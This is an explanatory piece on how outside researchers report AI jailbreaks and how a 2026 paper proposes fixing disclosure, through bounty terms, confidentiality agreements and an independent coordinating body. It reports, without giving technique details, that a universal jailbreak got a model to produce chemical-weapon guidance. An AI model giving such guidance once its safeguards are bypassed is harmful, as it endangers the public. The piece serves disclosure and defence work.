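Outsiders who find a jailbreak often have nowhere suitable to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to do so. Both companies pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreements bar them from publishing without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem, and may prevent them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

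Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, so he has a professional interest in outside testing. He also has experience reporting flaws. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe the flaws it finds are and decide alone when to fix them.

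Some secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak can help attackers until the developer fixes it. FAR.AI removed details from its public report, sent the full version to the companies before publishing, and offers it to governments and established researchers on request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep prompts and harmful answers confidential, but want them to be free to alert governments and other affected companies, and to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period.

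Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is closer to this. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies. But the programme pays nothing, and someone who has spent weeks on a jailbreak may be able to sell it to criminals instead.

Google argues that reporting programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks, although it inconvenienced ordinary programmers. Even if a fix takes longer, a developer that knows about a jailbreak can watch for accounts using it.

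In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and set a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has handled reports of software flaws in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, which sends reports about AI systems to the same centre, but the tool relies on developers choosing to respond.
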